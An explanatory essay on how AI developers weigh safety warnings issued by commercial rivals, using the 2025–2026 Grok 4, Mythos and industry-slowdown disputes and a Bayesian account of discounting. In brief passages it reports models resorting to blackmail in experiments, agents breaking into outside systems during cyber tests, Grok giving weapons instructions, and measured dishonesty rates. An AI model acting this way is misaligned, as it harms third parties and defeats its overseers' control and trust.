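# Credibility of safety warnings issued by a commercial competitor

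## What is a competitor's safety warning, and what must a rival decide about it?

In the AI industry, a safety warning is a statement that an AI model, a practice or a line of development could cause serious harm. Many of these warnings come from companies that build and sell AI. In those cases, the company that issues the warning (the warner) competes for customers, staff and political influence with the company that must decide whether to believe it and act on it (the receiver). The warning may be an honest report of a danger, a move in the competition, or both, and the receiver often cannot see the evidence behind it. In 2025 and 2026, the leading developers issued warnings about each other's products, their own models and the pace of the whole field.

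One early case is the criticism of xAI, which Elon Musk heads, in July 2025. xAI had just released Grok 4, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had not published a system card, the document in which a developer sets out a model's capabilities, limits and safety test results. Other leading developers usually published one, though OpenAI and Google had sometimes done so late. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had joined commitments that included openness about risk assessments. The week before Nolan's article, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised.

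Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, responded in a thread on X, which Zvi's newsletter *AI #125* quotes at length. He opened by saying that he had not wanted to post "since I work at a competitor", but that competition was not the point. He called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and the Hitler episode the smallest of the problems. He wrote that xAI had published no system card and no results from tests for dangerous capabilities, and that it was unclear whether Grok had received any safety training. The model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, he said, and its "companion mode" amplified the emotional dependence that chatbots already cause. He added that even DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with weak safeguards, at least sometimes required a jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's safeguards.

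Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's missing documentation "reckless". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that Marks conceded OpenAI and Google had "issues" too, but said they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented what they found, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that it was "false" that the company had run no dangerous-capability tests, but gave no results.

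xAI published results about five weeks later in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 answered 60 or 71 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the version, compared with 22.1 percent for human experts. xAI noted that such scores measure knowledge and do not necessarily mean more risk, and it described filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. With its safeguards on, the model refused almost all the harmful requests in xAI's own tests. xAI did not state when it had run these tests, so the results did not settle the disagreement between Marks and Hendrycks.

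After complaints about what xAI lacked, the AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized the quality of its new framework. To address the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions, xAI required a system to have a dishonesty rate below 50 percent before release on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4's rate was 43 percent. By April 2026 xAI was giving outside evaluators an early version of a model to test its refusals, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Critics had asked for changes in this direction, though nobody has shown that their criticism caused this one. In June 2026 a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes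 his claims, which remain allegations.

### Three kinds of warning

Barak and Marks were warning about a rival's product. Here the receiver knows more than the warner, because xAI knew what tests it had run and Barak could see only what it had published. Customers choosing a chatbot and governments considering disclosure rules also read the posts, and either group can put pressure on the receiver even if it dismisses the warning.

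When a company warns about its own model, it holds most of the evidence and the rival sees only what it releases. Ding (2026) opens *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* with Anthropic's disclosure on April 7, 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a programme, Project Glasswing, to help defenders patch the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described the presentation as "fear-based marketing". Defenders needed the information, but customers, investors and rivals also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. Ding argues that a rival can fully accept the evidence of danger and still read it as news about who is ahead.

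The remaining kind of warning concerns the whole field. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said within days of one another that AI development needed to slow down, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the threat to humanity. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the parties who mattered to the outcome: rival companies, whose cooperation the proposals required; the White House, which did not want to lose its lead over China; and Wall Street, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading towards very large share offerings (OpenAI said it would hold off for the year). In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. That sort of claim is much harder to check than a claim that a document is missing, because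 it is about systems that do not exist yet.

Field-wide warnings also contradict each other. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, the heads of several companies published rival accounts of what was dangerous. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta feared that a few gatekeepers would control powerful AI, while Amodei feared that dangerous capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Each account came with a policy proposal for Washington, and no one receiving the warnings could follow them all.

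### Four questions

The receiver of a warning must decide whether the warner is sincere, whether the claim is true, whether it applies to the receiver's own models, and whether the recommended action follows. These are separate questions, and asking whether the warner is trustworthy conflates them.

The Grok dispute shows that a critic's sincerity and the truth of his claim are separate questions. Barak worked for OpenAI, which stood to gain if customers thought xAI careless. But his central claim, that there was no system card, was true and anyone could confirm it. It would have been true even if he had posted purely to help OpenAI. Marks's broader statement may be the opposite case. Nothing suggests that he doubted it, but if Hendrycks was right that xAI had tested the model before release, Marks was wrong about the testing. He was inferring from xAI's silence, which an honest person can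 easily get wrong. His statement can be defended if it is read more narrowly, as saying that xAI had not both tested the model *and* documented the findings. Elsewhere he wondered which evaluations the company had run, which suggests he was less certain than his statement sounds.

A rival must also decide whether the warning applies to it. This takes little thought when the warning is about the rival's own product, but it matters much more when a company warns about a model that only it has. OpenAI could believe all the claims about Mythos and still not know whether its own models had the same ability or whether its own safeguards would hold. By August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken into external systems during cybersecurity tests. A third developer would have had trouble treating these break-ins as a quirk of one company's training.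 The warner can also test rivals' models directly. Nolan cites an Anthropic study in which leading systems from OpenAI, Google and others frequently resorted to blackmail in experiments that left them few other options.

The last question is about remedies, on which companies that agree about the danger can still disagree sharply. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first long stage of training, with lower perplexity meaning better prediction.

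Four days later Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied with two objections, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Each lab measures the score on its own private code, so nobody can compare the numbers. And a cap on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. As evidence, he cited two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity), about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A receiver could accept OpenAI's account of the danger in full and still reject its measure on these grounds. Kaplan also works for a competitor, so the same four questions apply to his reply.

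### What makes a statement informative

A few terms from economics and statistics help describe how much a warning should persuade a sceptical rival. *Cheap talk* is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and that nobody can check. Barak's assurance about his motives was cheap talk, even if sincere, because a critic who cared only about OpenAI's market share would have written the same sentence.

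A *costly signal* is an act that would hurt an insincere warner more than a sincere one, so a large sacrifice is not enough by itself. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions). Amodei called this "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay gives Anthropic more safety if it really fears what an under-secured model could do, but only publicity if it is pretending. The signal is therefore weaker the more that publicity is worth. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which gives a rival reason to wonder how much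 the publicity was worth.

*Verifiable evidence* is evidence that the warner can show or withhold but cannot fake. The missing system card came close to this, since anyone could look for it. Barak's complaint about chemical weapons also came close, because any subscriber could check it by asking Grok; Zvi describes a tester who did so and received detailed instructions. In Ding's model, the laboratories with the most valuable leads withhold true findings more often than the others, because they lose most if a rival speeds up. A receiver who hears nothing therefore should not conclude that nobody has found anything.

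The *likelihood ratio* puts these ideas on one scale. It is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger is real})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger is not real})}$$

Suppose an invented company warns in eight of ten cases where the danger is real and in two of ten where it is not. The ratio of the two rates is 4, and its warnings deserve attention. If the company also warned in eight of ten harmless cases, because alarm is good for business, the ratio would be 1 and its warnings should change nobody's mind, even when they are correct. A rival that suspects the company's motives suspects that it warns too often when there is no danger. The *discount* is how much less the receiver changes its mind because the warner is a competitor. Costly signals and verifiable evidence reduce the discount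 by making a warning less likely when there is no danger.

### Two ways of being wrong

The receiver of a warning can err by ignoring a real danger or by taking precautions against an unreal one. How sure it needs to be before acting depends on how much it would lose from each error. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* should the danger be real, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the danger is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is fifty times the cost, a probability above 2 percent is enough. So a company can think a rival's warning is probably self-serving and still have good reason to act on it, provided that acting requires little sacrifice. Publishing the results of tests it has already run takes little effort, but holding back a frontier model for six weeks is a large sacrifice when, by Amodei's account, the American companies are rarely more than a few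 months apart.

Two things make a company more likely to ignore a competitor's warning. First, it bears the whole cost of a delay, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, so it counts only part of that harm when deciding. Second, although a company that ignores a real danger may have an accident to explain, one that takes precautions and sees no accident usually cannot tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was never there, and its managers may remember only the lost sales.

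A company that issues a safety warning needs its rivals to believe it, because stopping alone may achieve little. Amodei, quoted by Ortutay, regards a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. When competitors are a few months behind, a company that abandons a dangerous line of work delays the danger only by about that long, because a competitor will then do the same work. Warning the rivals could in principle slow all of them. But if they take the warning for marketing, they will keep their pace, and the company will have publicly called its own work dangerous without slowing anyone. If it then continues that work, the rivals will take that as a sign that it never meant the warning.

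## What could a company gain by warning about AI dangers?

Critics of the AI companies have suggested four things a company could gain by warning about AI dangers: slowing a competitor, winning favourable rules, building a reputation for safety, and impressing investors with the power of its product. Showing that a company would profit from being believed is easy but proves little, because a company can also profit from a true warning. A rival can learn more by checking whether the company does anything that a sincere company would be unlikely to do. Much of the conduct that critics cite is about as likely from a sincere company as from a cynical one, so it should change a rival's view of the warning only slightly.

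### Slowing a competitor

When the leading developers are only months apart, a company that issues a warning benefits from any delay to a rival. The warning can cause a delay if the rival heeds it, the rival's customers hesitate or a government intervenes. Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety to bring about such a delay. VandeHei (2026) reports in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* that Sharka believes that the technology has reached a plateau, that the labs train the frightening behaviour into their agents, and that a slowdown would give them time to build AI that matches their hype.

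A company that only wanted to delay its competitors would urge them to stop while continuing its own work. Anthropic's conduct in the first half of 2026 looked a little like this. It proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. In February it had divided its internal guidelines into two columns, one for what it would refuse to do even if others did it, and one for what the whole industry should avoid but Anthropic would not give up alone. During this period, Anthropic and OpenAI each released new models every four to six weeks.

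A sincere company could do all of this too. If stopping alone delays a danger by only a few months, a company that fears the danger will want a joint pause and see little point in going first. An offer to pause if others do is therefore weak evidence of motive. Stopping without waiting for the others, as OpenAI did when it paused training of its most advanced models and Anthropic did with its six-week delay, is stronger evidence.

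A joint pause also favours the companies that are ahead, because it freezes the ranking. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, describes Western frontier developers as all for a slowdown and the proponents of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as "far less keen". This split would be expected if each camp followed its commercial interest, but also if the people closest to the most powerful systems had seen the most to worry about.

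A company can want its rivals slowed because it sincerely believes its own warnings. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues against the view that safety-minded companies must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He would prefer a global pause. Without one, he wants the safety-minded companies as far ahead as possible, so that they can use their lead for safety research before less careful developers catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is functionally the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race, because in both the good side accelerates to stay ahead of the bad. He is uncomfortable with both plans.

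If Anthropic's leaders truly believed that Meta would handle powerful AI recklessly, they would have at least as much reason to want Meta slowed as if they cared only about sales. Proving they were sincere would therefore not remove the conflict of interest. Amodei denies holding the extreme form of this belief. In an interview that Lichtenberg (2025) covers in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, he called it an "outrageous lie" that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry.

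### Winning favourable rules

The most common charge is *regulatory capture*, in which a company shapes rules to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

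The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in a 1983 paper, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, how a company might profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. Higher costs lead the competitors to raise their prices, which lets the company charge more too, even if no competitor closes. The company can profit at once, whereas one that cuts its prices to drive out competitors must lose money first and hope to recover it later. The strategy can be profitable even if it raises the company's own costs, as long as the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

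Suppose a new rule costs every AI company $2 million a year in testing, lawyers and paperwork, whatever its size. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a large company with $2 billion in revenue, and 20 percent for a small one with $10 million. If the small company used to make a profit of $1.5 million a year, it now loses $500,000 a year and closes. Half of what its customers spent with it, $5 million a year, moves to the large company, which keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar after the cost of serving them. The large company therefore earns an extra $3 million a year, more than the $2 million it pays to comply. If ten such competitors close, it earns an extra $30 million a year and still pays $2 million to comply.

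The economist Bruce Yandle, also in 1983, explained why such rules find political support, using the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the two groups never had to speak to each other. In AI, a single company can have both motives. Anthropic employs people who fear a catastrophe, and it sells a product that strict rules might protect from competition.

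The Baptists in Yandle's story may still have been right about drink, but they and the bootleggers wanted different things from the details of the law. The Baptists wanted the bootleggers to stop selling too, while the bootleggers wanted the police to watch the shops. The story suggests checking whether a rule requested by an AI company would bind that company, and whether it would drive out firms too small to pose the danger.

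California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in 2026, allows such a test. It requires AI developers to publish safety information and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse the bill publicly, and OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it". The law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

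Under these thresholds the example gives the opposite result. The small company pays nothing, and the large one pays $2 million without eliminating a competitor. Even a developer just above the revenue threshold would pay only 0.4 percent of its revenue. Some lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, apply to any developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. But a chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, which costs about $140 million at two dollars an hour. Newer chips lower that cost, but hardly to a level a ten-person start-up could afford.

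The other large companies' reluctance also counts against Sacks's argument. If the law had protected incumbents from start-ups, Google, Meta and OpenAI would have gained from it as much as Anthropic, so one would expect them to have supported it too, but only Anthropic did. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the company would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed the state law because Congress was slow. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

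SB 53 does not fully clear Anthropic. Sacks was complaining about laws in many states, and a start-up may have to read fifty of them to learn that most exempt it. California can also lower the thresholds later; the law provides for a yearly review of its definitions. And Anthropic may have gained on its large competitors. It already published much of what the law requires, so it had little to change, while a company like xAI, which had released Grok 4 without a system card, had more. The motives are again hard to separate, because a sincere warner would also want careless developers to have to publish their tests.

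In a June 2026 essay, Amodei went further than his earlier proposals and called for the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller objects that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford the tests and the staff to handle complex rules, while "a ten-person start-up cannot". But Miller himself describes the tests as applying to frontier models, which few ten-person start-ups train.

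His argument is stronger on open-weight models. Many small firms build their products on free downloadable models, and if the law kept those models off the market, the firms would have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic. Nvidia made a similar accusation in 2025, when it told Lichtenberg that "regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic. A revenue threshold would not solve this problem. Nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it, so a rule that required developers to keep control of their models would prevent companies of any size from releasing them openly.

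If Amodei is right, open models become more dangerous as they become more powerful, but they also become a greater threat to his company's sales. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, reached the frontier in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, but stopped short of supporting a blanket ban. A company intent on removing this competition would have had a good opportunity to ask for a ban.

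Some people who want regulation also worry about who will write it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The same worry would apply to the standards body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026, because the industry would fund it, although the federal government would oversee it. Reason's libertarian critique, *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that leave AI less transparent and more consolidated. That could be true even if everyone warning about AI were sincere, because well-meant rules can also protect incumbents.

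Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, suspects that the labs want fewer rules. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that, to Huang's knowledge, no company head had ever sought an exemption from antitrust or product liability law in order to slow down. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. Companies that agreed to release models less often would each save the money they spend trying to outpace one another, while their customers would wait longer for new models.

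AI labs might need an antitrust exemption whether they sincerely want to slow down together or want to form a cartel, so requesting one does not by itself show which they want. Their attitude to inspection is better evidence, since a cartel would prefer to keep outsiders away. Amodei has proposed independent safety evaluators, and OpenAI has argued for independent auditors if the government will not regulate. Huang also supports outside auditors.

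### Building a safety brand

Customers cannot easily inspect how safe a model is, so they rely on the developer's reputation, and a company that talks about dangers seems to have thought about them. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls Anthropic the industry's "self-appointed safety leader". *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, applies this idea to events in September 2026, when the engineer Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and posted a call for a pause. According to the report, Anthropic and OpenAI treated his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. This is an inference about motive, which the report draws from experts, analysts and former government evaluators.

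OpenAI's answer partly concedes the point, because its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that people "want to know AI is being developed safely", and a safety brand would meet that demand. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. It has never hidden that it competes on safety. Amodei speaks of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems. Under that theory, a careful company should win customers, because its success gives others a reason to copy it. If Anthropic profits from its reputation, then the plan is working, and the profit is no evidence of whether Anthropic believes its warnings.

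Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a charge that is more specific and easier to test. She told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that exist now, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, says much the same about job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. If the warnings served as a distraction, the companies would say far more about remote dangers than about harm they were already causing. The record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, which does not help either company's reputation. But OpenAI may not have been able to keep its incident quiet, because its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a well-known AI platform.

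### Impressing investors

A company that warns its product could destroy the world also implies that the product is powerful. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their work could wipe out humanity mean that it is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". Altman expressed a similar suspicion of Anthropic when he complained about "fear-based marketing". Sharka thinks the labs want to prop up their valuations before an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, told AFP that the labs' talk of a slowdown struck him as "pre-IPO marketing" to calm a public backlash.

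Most of the evidence for this charge is about timing. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed for IPOs within the same fortnight in June. The model releases are weak evidence, because a company that releases a model every four to six weeks has a one-third to one-half chance of releasing one in any given fortnight. The filings are stronger evidence, because each company files for an IPO only once.

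Even so, OpenAI has been calling for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capability since 2023, long before it made any filing. In September, the companies were responding to Coxon's resignation, and he had chosen its date. If a company is nearly always raising money, nearly all its warnings will also come shortly before it raises some.

A warning's content may reveal more than its date. Investors have reason to buy when they hear that a model is extremely capable, but hearing that its developer may lose control of it gives them reason to think of lawsuits and bans. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design and train their successors with little human help. OpenAI predicted this by March 2028 and treated it as a goal, promising everyone a personal AI that could be more transformative than electricity.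 Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain and warned of a loss of control. OpenAI's version is closer to a pitch to investors, so a rival has more reason to discount it.

### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

In October, Scott Alexander (2026) replied to all of these charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He calls them "clearly false" and argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

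To show what outside experts think, he cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. He also cites two of the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton (who left Google in 2023 to speak freely) and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people who quit the labs to warn of the dangers. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

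This evidence shows that people with no shares to sell hold the same fear, so a commercial motive isn't needed to explain it. It does not quite support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned", because he cites no comparable survey of company staff. People who answer a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than those who ignore it. Even if the fear is widespread, a company can still exaggerate a warning about a particular model.

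The argument from history is mainly about Amodei. In October 2013, he did not work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. That month he took part in a discussion of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others concerned about AI safety, which fills 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get competing developers to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

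The record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears for an IPO in 2026. It also shows that he wanted labs to cooperate nine years before he asked them to slow down together. But a sincere founder can still time or frame a warning for profit. He decides whether to publish before or after a share offering, which danger to put first and which remedy to recommend, and he employs people to sell the product. Amodei's incentives have also changed since 2013. Evidence that AI was safer than he thought would now be awkward for his company's reputation, and he might judge it more harshly without noticing. His history also doesn't show that other people who warn about AI are sincere. Brockman's questions in 2017 suggest that two people in one company can hear the same warning and care about different parts of it.

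There are good reasons to think the alleged plots would make no sense as strategy. A company that tells the public its product might kill everyone invites bans and lawsuits and frightens customers. Seeking favourable regulation this way also requires a government willing to grant it, and Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" that helps China. Even Huang, who suspects the labs' motives, says that alarmism is hurting the industry. If he is right, it would be a strange way to seek profit. But Jacobin observes that the warnings have not hurt the companies' business, and companies do sometimes pursue bad strategies. The argument is much stronger against an elaborate secret plan than against the possibility that a company believes its warning and times it for marketing purposes.

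Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that people in the labs believe their own warnings, but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe them. He thinks that practically the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalists, a movement with roots in online discussions of reasoning and AI. If so, many of the people who agree about the dangers got the idea from the same place, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. This weakens Alexander's list of departed employees more than it weakens the survey, whose respondents qualified by presenting papers at conferences.

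### What the sceptics sell

Several of the loudest critics have products of their own. Nvidia sells the chips the industry runs on, so a slowdown would cut demand for them, and the export controls that Anthropic supports would keep some of them out of China. If commercial interest guided Huang's views, he would oppose safety measures that reduce chip sales and support those that increase them, and he mostly does. He dismisses calls to slow down, but he supports auditors and says that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold, which would require many more chips. However, he also told the journalist Ezra Klein that if the labs cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", which fits less well because those labs are among the biggest users of his chips.

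Huang also applies his standard of evidence unevenly. According to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026), he complained that Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance of societal collapse was "not grounded on science". Hinton had himself called such estimates a "wild guess", but Huang offered no research either when he told CBS there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030.

Mark Zuckerberg makes a subtler charge. He published it first in a July 2026 Wall Street Journal op-ed, which Battelle (2026) quotes in *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, and then in a long August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. In the essay, he says he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He also finds something "inherently problematic" in the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. These objections are reasonable, but they are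 also a safety warning from a competitor, since he is telling the public that a few powerful labs are a danger.

The same four gains are therefore open to Meta. Distrust of closed labs could slow OpenAI and Anthropic and help defeat rules against open models. "Superintelligence for everyone" is a brand, and a promise of superintelligence within a few years is good news for shareholders. The essay also describes the personal agents that Meta plans to offer to billions of people. Barmann (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Pens Arguably Out of Touch and Self-Serving Manifesto*, reads the essay as an argument that Meta's AI will be better for humanity than its competitors'. Amodei had his fears before his company existed, whereas Meta's enthusiasm for open models has varied with its plans. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, note that Meta fully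 supported open models for years but has pivoted in the past year or so.

Other sceptics have similar stakes. Yann LeCun, the third godfather of AI, has made arguments like Sacks's about sidelining competitors, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Sacks invests in technology companies. Seymour, Karpf and Noah have no rival model to sell, though they have political commitments, as Alexander does. Their views show that people can be suspicious of the warnings without a commercial motive, just as the academics in the survey show that people can fear AI without one. The survey also gives the sceptics some support, since a large minority of the researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent.

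Alexander's argument from strategy casts more doubt on the sceptics' statements than on the labs' warnings. It is hard to explain why a company would frighten its own customers, but a chipmaker has an obvious commercial reason to tell the public not to worry. Huang is about as likely to offer reassurance if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, so his reassurance by itself should count for very little with a rival. His arguments may still be good, and a rival can assess them without trusting him.

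Sharka's company, Domyn, which investors recently valued at $2 billion, competes with the companies he calls liars by selling businesses AI systems that they own and control themselves. This commercial interest doesn't make him wrong. But anybody can check his claim that AI has reached a plateau, and it is false. Vitalik Buterin remarks that by November, a technology that had meant chatbots two years earlier was proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Sharka's claim that the labs train their agents to misbehave is harder to check. OpenAI and Anthropic answer that their fears come from private tests and from models he has never seen. That may well be true, but he has no way to confirm it.

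## How far should a rational rival discount the warning?

A rival that cannot confirm a warning can still work out how far to change its mind by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rival has to estimate how likely the danger was before the warning, how often the warner speaks up when a danger is real, and how often it does so when there is none (its false-alarm rate).

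### One warning, three false-alarm rates

Imagine 1,000 suspected dangers, of which 100 are real, so that the rival starts at 10 percent. The warner speaks up about 90 of the 100 real ones. If it also warns about 30 percent of the 900 harmless ones, it issues 270 false warnings beside the 90 true ones. A rival that hears one of these 360 warnings should put the chance of danger at 90/360, or 25 percent. A more careful company that warned about only 5 percent of the harmless ones would issue 45 false warnings, and the chance would be 90/135, or 67 percent. A company that warned about 90 percent of them would issue 810, and the rival would be back at 10 percent, having learned nothing. With *f* for the false-alarm rate, the calculation is:

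$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + f \times 0.9}$$

Suppose the rival thinks that a university laboratory would raise a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless cases, and a competitor in 30 percent. A warning from the laboratory would raise the rival's estimate of the probability that the danger is real by 57 percentage points, while the same warning from the competitor would raise it by 15, a discount of 42 points.

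The warner's motive matters only because it affects how often the company warns when there is a real danger and how often it warns when there is none. If two companies each warn in 90 percent of dangerous cases and 30 percent of harmless ones, their warnings deserve equal belief, even if one raises false alarms because alarm is good for business and the other because its staff frighten easily. A greedy company with cautious lawyers might even have a lower false-alarm rate than an earnest one. The rival needs to know how much more often the prospect of profit makes a competitor warn when nothing is wrong.

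Usually the rival does not know the warner's false-alarm rate. Suppose it thinks the warner is equally likely to be careful (5 percent) or loose (30 percent). The chance that the warning is true is then 36 percent, not the 46 percent given by averaging the 67 percent for a careful company and the 25 percent for a loose one. Over 1,000 cases the careful company would issue 135 warnings and the loose one 360, so any given warning probably came from a loose company. A warning therefore raises the chance that the company is loose from 50 to 73 percent. Even an honest newcomer with no record loses some credibility when it issues its first warning.

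Companies can also reasonably disagree because they start from different probabilities. A rival that starts at 1 percent should only reach 3 percent after a warning from the loose company and 15 percent after one from the careful company. If Huang's "0% chance" is taken literally, no warning could raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Rivals' alarms in older industries can help set a sensible starting figure, and a company's own past warnings can help estimate its false-alarm rate.

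### When a doubtful warning is worth checking

A receiver does not have to choose between believing a warning and ignoring it, because it can often run a test. The rule for precautions carries over to tests. If *p* is the probability of danger after the warning, *A* is the loss that the test would avert if the danger is real, and *K* is the cost of the test, then the test is worth running when

$$p \times A > K$$

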